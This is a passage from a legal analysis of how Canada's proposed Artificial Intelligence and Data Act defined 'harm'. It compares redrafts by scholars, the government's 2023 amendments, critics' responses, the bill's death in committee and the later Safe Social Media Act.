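| Effect of an AI system | AIDA as introduced | Kim and Thomasen | Cofone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a public wetland | Not harm | Harm | Probably harm |
| A community loses control of recordings of its language | Not harm in itself | Harm only if the group suffers financially or psychologically | Probably harm |
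| An image generator nearly always shows doctors as men | Probably not harm | Harm only if women suffer psychologically as a group | Possibly dignitary harm |
| A campaign targets voters using lawfully bought data and changes an election result | Not harm | Not harm | Possibly intangible harm |

Kim and Thomasen's wording would not have covered election manipulation in general. Even if the whole electorate counts as a group, a changed result does not injure anyone, damage public property or directly cause economic loss. A court might not have counted the electorate as a group, since the Criminal Code's rules on hate propaganda define "identifiable group" as a section of the public distinguished by a characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Because fear can be psychological harm, the redraft could have covered a campaign that frightened a religious minority away from the polls, but not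 one that misled voters generally.

The same limit affects some of Kim and Thomasen's examples. Their redraft changed who could suffer harm but, except for property, not what counted as harm, so a union's loss of bargaining power would still have counted only if it led to lost income or psychological harm. They presented the redraft as a minimum and expected regulations to do more, but regulations could not have extended a duty to reduce "harm" beyond the Act's definition of it.

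Cofone intended to cover elections. His brief gives harm to democracy as an example of the group harms he wanted the Act to recognise, but his proposed text does not mention democracy. Courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples beside it, and an unfair election is not much like psychological or emotional harm. A firm facing a fine could have argued that the definition gave it no warning. Adding election interference to the examples would have made it much clearer that the definition covered elections.

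### What a firm would have had to measure

Kim and Thomasen's redraft would have required firms to estimate losses across a group. They mention that free AI-generated artwork can reduce the value of artists' work. Suppose the average income of 20,000 illustrators falls from C$40,000 to C$36,000 a year after several image generators come out. The group loses C$80 million a year, but each developer would need to work out how much of that loss its own system caused.

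Another question is whether losses from ordinary competition should count as harm. AIDA's original definition already raised it, because it covered an individual's economic loss with no exception for lawful competition. Counting losses across a whole trade would have made the question harder to ignore.

Under Cofone's redraft, a social media company might have had to estimate its effect on an election. It could use a new ranking system for a random half of its users and ask people in both halves whether they voted. If turnout were about 60% and the company surveyed 10,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in turnout would be about 1.4 percentage points. The survey could easily miss a one-point drop, even though a drop that small might change a close result.

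Exposure would be easier to measure, for example by counting how many users the system showed a false polling date. A law could require firms to reduce that number without requiring them to prove how many people failed to vote. Dignitary harm is similarly hard to measure. A firm can count how often its image generator shows women as doctors, but it cannot tell from that count how much imbalance harms women's dignity.

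Cofone's redraft would have made the reporting duty and the Minister's power to stop a system also apply to cases of discrimination, as would the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's proposal to count biased output as harm.

Cofone's proposed right to sue was narrower than his definition. It allowed an individual to claim for loss or injury "that the individual has suffered", so a community could not have sued for a loss its members shared. That would have left harm to democracy mainly to the regulator, which Cofone thought better placed than the courts to address harm to public goods.

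### Society in the government's amendments

The motions that Champagne sent to the committee on 28 November 2023 left the definitions of "harm" and "biased output" unchanged, along with the Act's purpose clause. They added a definition of "general-purpose system" just before "harm" and rewrote the definition of "high-impact system" just after it. The consolidated text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) gives the definitions of "harm" and "biased output" in their original wording.

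ISED reported in the guide that accompanied the motions that people had stressed the need to consider broad effects on society and human rights. In its amendments, the government responded mainly by choosing which systems to regulate.

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a list of seven classes:

- employment decisions
- decisions about services to individuals
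- biometric identification, and the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- law enforcement

The cabinet could have changed the list by regulation. A new subsection, 36.1(2), would have required it to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals and on "the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society". It would also have had to consider how severe and extensive those impacts were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether other laws already regulated the use adequately.

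This would have allowed the cabinet to add software for targeting political advertising to the list of high-impact systems because of its possible effect on elections. But the suppliers' duties would still have been to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, so they would not have had to reduce the risk to elections that was the reason for regulating the software.

The class for online content already had this problem. ISED said it chose the class because these systems play a broad and cumulative role in society. It acknowledged that their biases might not immediately affect anyone's "health, well-being, or livelihood" but could still affect fairness and autonomy. That comes close to describing an effect outside AIDA's definition of harm.

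Some of ISED's other examples did fit the existing definitions. A moderation system that wrongly removes posts in a minority's dialect could be producing biased output, and a ranking system that keeps showing distressing material to a child could cause psychological harm.

### General-purpose systems and synthetic media

The amendments would also have created duties for general-purpose systems, which are designed for many fields and purposes, such as large chatbots. ISED gave "societal-scale risks" as one reason, and mentioned the effect of undetectable synthetic content on disinformation and democratic institutions.

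Paragraph 7(1)(g) would have applied before a provider first released a general-purpose system that generated text, images, audio or video. The provider would have had to make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free, publicly available software. It could have used watermarking, which hides a signal in the content that software can detect. ISED chose a best-efforts standard because watermarking was still under development.

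This duty did not depend on the definition of harm. It would have applied to a fake recording of an election candidate even if the recording injured no one, so it was the amendments' clearest protection for elections. But the duty would have fallen on the system's provider, not on whoever posted the recording, and voters might still have heard the recording without checking it. It also would not have covered genuine material that a campaign targeted at selected voters.

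Under a revised section 6, an AI system would also have had to identify itself if someone might reasonably mistake it for a human. The requirement would have applied to every AI system within the Act's scope, including those that were neither high-impact nor general-purpose.

### The gap between assessing and reducing

The amendments would have required providers to assess a wider range of effects than they had to reduce. Before releasing a high-impact system, a provider would have had to assess the "adverse impacts" of the system's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses (paragraph 10(1)(a)). The next paragraph would have required measures against "any risks of harm or biased output" from those uses. Paragraphs 7(1)(b) and (c) would have set the same two requirements for general-purpose systems.

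The amendments did not define "adverse impacts". Subsection 36.1(2) used the phrase for effects on society as well as on individuals, and courts generally presume that a phrase has the same meaning throughout an Act. The assessment would therefore probably have included effects on society, although regulations could have settled its scope. Developers of machine learning models for high-impact systems would have had an even narrower duty, because paragraph 9(1)(b) mentioned only biased output.

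Suppose a social media company develops a system that ranks posts by how likely people are to share them. The system is high-impact because it prioritises online content. The company assesses its adverse impacts and finds that:

- some teenagers see more posts about self-harm and become distressed
- posts in a dialect spoken mainly by a racial minority reach 30% fewer people than similar posts
- posts giving a false polling date reach 400,000 voters

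The company must reduce the risk to the teenagers, because distress can be psychological harm. It probably must also deal with the dialect problem, since the dialect is a proxy for race and the company would struggle to justify the difference. It must then test whether its measures work.

The company would have no such duty about the false polling date, because a voter who misses the election has not suffered injury, property damage or economic loss, and the system has not treated her worse on a prohibited ground. The company would have to keep records showing that it had carried out the assessment. But it would not have to publish what it found about the election, because the public description required by section 11 covers how the system is used, what output it generates and how the company reduces harm and biased output.

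Regulations could have closed this gap. Paragraph 10(1)(g) required providers to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", and the cabinet could have used it to make platforms limit the spread of false polling dates. ISED seems to have had something like this in mind, because its guide said regulations would ensure that firms quickly identified and addressed the adverse impacts of content systems.

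In a speech published on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament said that Simon Kennedy, ISED's deputy minister, had told industry groups in November 2023 that the provision on content ranking was meant to tackle misinformation. If so, the amendments left the cabinet to set the main rule on misinformation by regulation. A platform might have challenged such a regulation, since one of the Act's two stated purposes was to prevent harm to individuals and their interests. The other purpose, to set common requirements for AI systems, would have given the government a stronger defence.

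Parliament could have closed the gap itself by requiring providers to reduce the adverse impacts they found. That duty would have been very broad, because adverse impacts on the economy might include job losses from a system that worked as intended. A short list of risks, such as interference with voting, would have been easier to follow and enforce.

### Reactions to the amendments

The amendments did not satisfy critics who wanted a wider definition of harm. Cofone still asked for a new definition in a brief that came more than two months later. In March 2024 three organisations, including the digital rights group OpenMedia, and six individuals proposed further changes. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, called AIDA "fundamentally broken" and asked the committee to separate it from the rest of Bill C-27. They offered their wording in case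 the committee went ahead anyway.

Their definition of harm used LEAF's wording and added both biased output and harm to the fundamental human rights of an individual or identifiable group. They also wanted the purpose clause to mention risks to the environment and democracy. They rewrote paragraph 9(1)(b) so that developers of machine learning models would have had to reduce risks of harm as well as biased output, and extended the paragraph to models for any AI system. They did not change the matching clauses for high-impact and general-purpose systems, but their wider definition of harm would have broadened those clauses too. False polling dates, for example, might have counted as harm to the right to vote. Lawful persuasion would have been harder to fit within the definition, and they listed misinformation among the problems that would remain even if the committee accepted all their proposals.

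The group also objected that neither the bill nor the amendments mentioned Indigenous data sovereignty, and that the government had not meaningfully consulted Indigenous peoples.

Other critics thought the bill already covered too much. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman pointed out that the definition of harm had no minimum severity, so it might include "hurt feelings". The listed uses did not have to pose any risk of harm. He called the factors for changing the list a significant improvement but noted that the cabinet only had to consider them, so it could have regulated a use that another law already covered adequately.

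Sookman's criticism of the threshold is fair, but a minimum loss for each person would have weakened protection against widespread harm. In the earlier example of 50,000 borrowers who each lose C$40, no single loss might be large enough to count, although they total C$2 million. A threshold based on the total loss would avoid this. ISED said in its guide that compliance would take little effort for low-risk uses, but as Sookman noted, the guide had no legal effect.

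*Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, made a similar objection about breadth. It gave the example of a family-owned phone repair shop that uses AI to decide which customers to serve first, based on which parts are available. The shop would have fallen into the same class as a business using AI to price life insurance. The example may overstate the problem, because the amended Act covered the operation of a system only if the system was used in international or interprovincial trade, and a local shop might not have met that test. But ITIF was right that the list had no exception for harmless uses, and it recommended starting again.

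The Global Network Initiative works on free expression and privacy in technology, and its *GNI Statement on the Proposed AIDA Amendments in Canada* (2024) focused on free expression. The organisation warned that requiring platforms to meet the rules before introducing any AI moderation tool could slow their response to harmful content. It also warned that the rules could overlap with the Online Harms Act, a separate bill the government had just introduced.

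Sookman considered misinformation on digital platforms one of the greatest risks to society and democracy, but he wanted Parliament to write the rules because they affect freedom of speech. This is a good argument against relying on regulations to fill the gap in AIDA. It would still support protecting elections through a specific duty that members of Parliament could debate.

Sookman, ITIF and the Global Network Initiative all observed that the EU AI Act did not treat content moderation as high-risk. The EU regulates it through the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from their ranking systems. The Digital Services Act therefore combines assessing and reducing risks, which AIDA's amendments separated, and it applies to far fewer companies than the amended AIDA would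 have.

### The end of the bill

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology never reached AIDA, which was in clause 39 of Bill C-27, so it did not vote on the government's amendments to AIDA or on any redraft of its definition of harm. At the committee's last meeting on the bill, on 26 September 2024, members were still debating clause 2, which contained the main privacy law (*Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024).

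The committee began going through the bill clause by clause in April 2024 and had considered only 11 amendments by November. The parties disagreed over both AIDA and a proposed privacy tribunal. The delay was not due to a lack of interest in AI. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, prepared by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that harms from AI, including collective harms, came up in 65% of the committee's meetings, more than any other issue.

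Champagne accused the opposition of slowing the bill down. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, replied with a motion accusing Liberal members of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, but later withdrew it. In November the committee confirmed that it would not return to the bill before February 2025, but the session ended in January.

### Federal proposals since AIDA

No general replacement for AIDA appears to have reached Parliament by late 2026. The closest federal bill is the narrower Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate social media services, AI chatbots and some other online services. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) lists it at second reading. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's implications for constitutional rights, reached the House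 on 19 October.

Bill C-34 takes a different approach to harm. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that the bill targets seven types of harmful content, including intimate content shared without consent. Companies would have to reduce the risk that users encounter such content, according to BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, a law firm briefing. paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill also includes crisis protocols for chatbots in cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

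A list of harmful content gives firms a clearer target than a broad definition of harm. It also avoids the need to show that a particular person suffered a loss. But it does not cover a ranking system's wider effect on public debate when the individual posts contain nothing on the list. The bill also would not replace AIDA's rules for AI systems used in hiring or lending.

The government is considering transparency separately. In July 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, asked Canadians for their views on AI transparency, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026). The 2023 amendments to AIDA would have required AI systems to identify themselves and providers to make synthetic media detectable.
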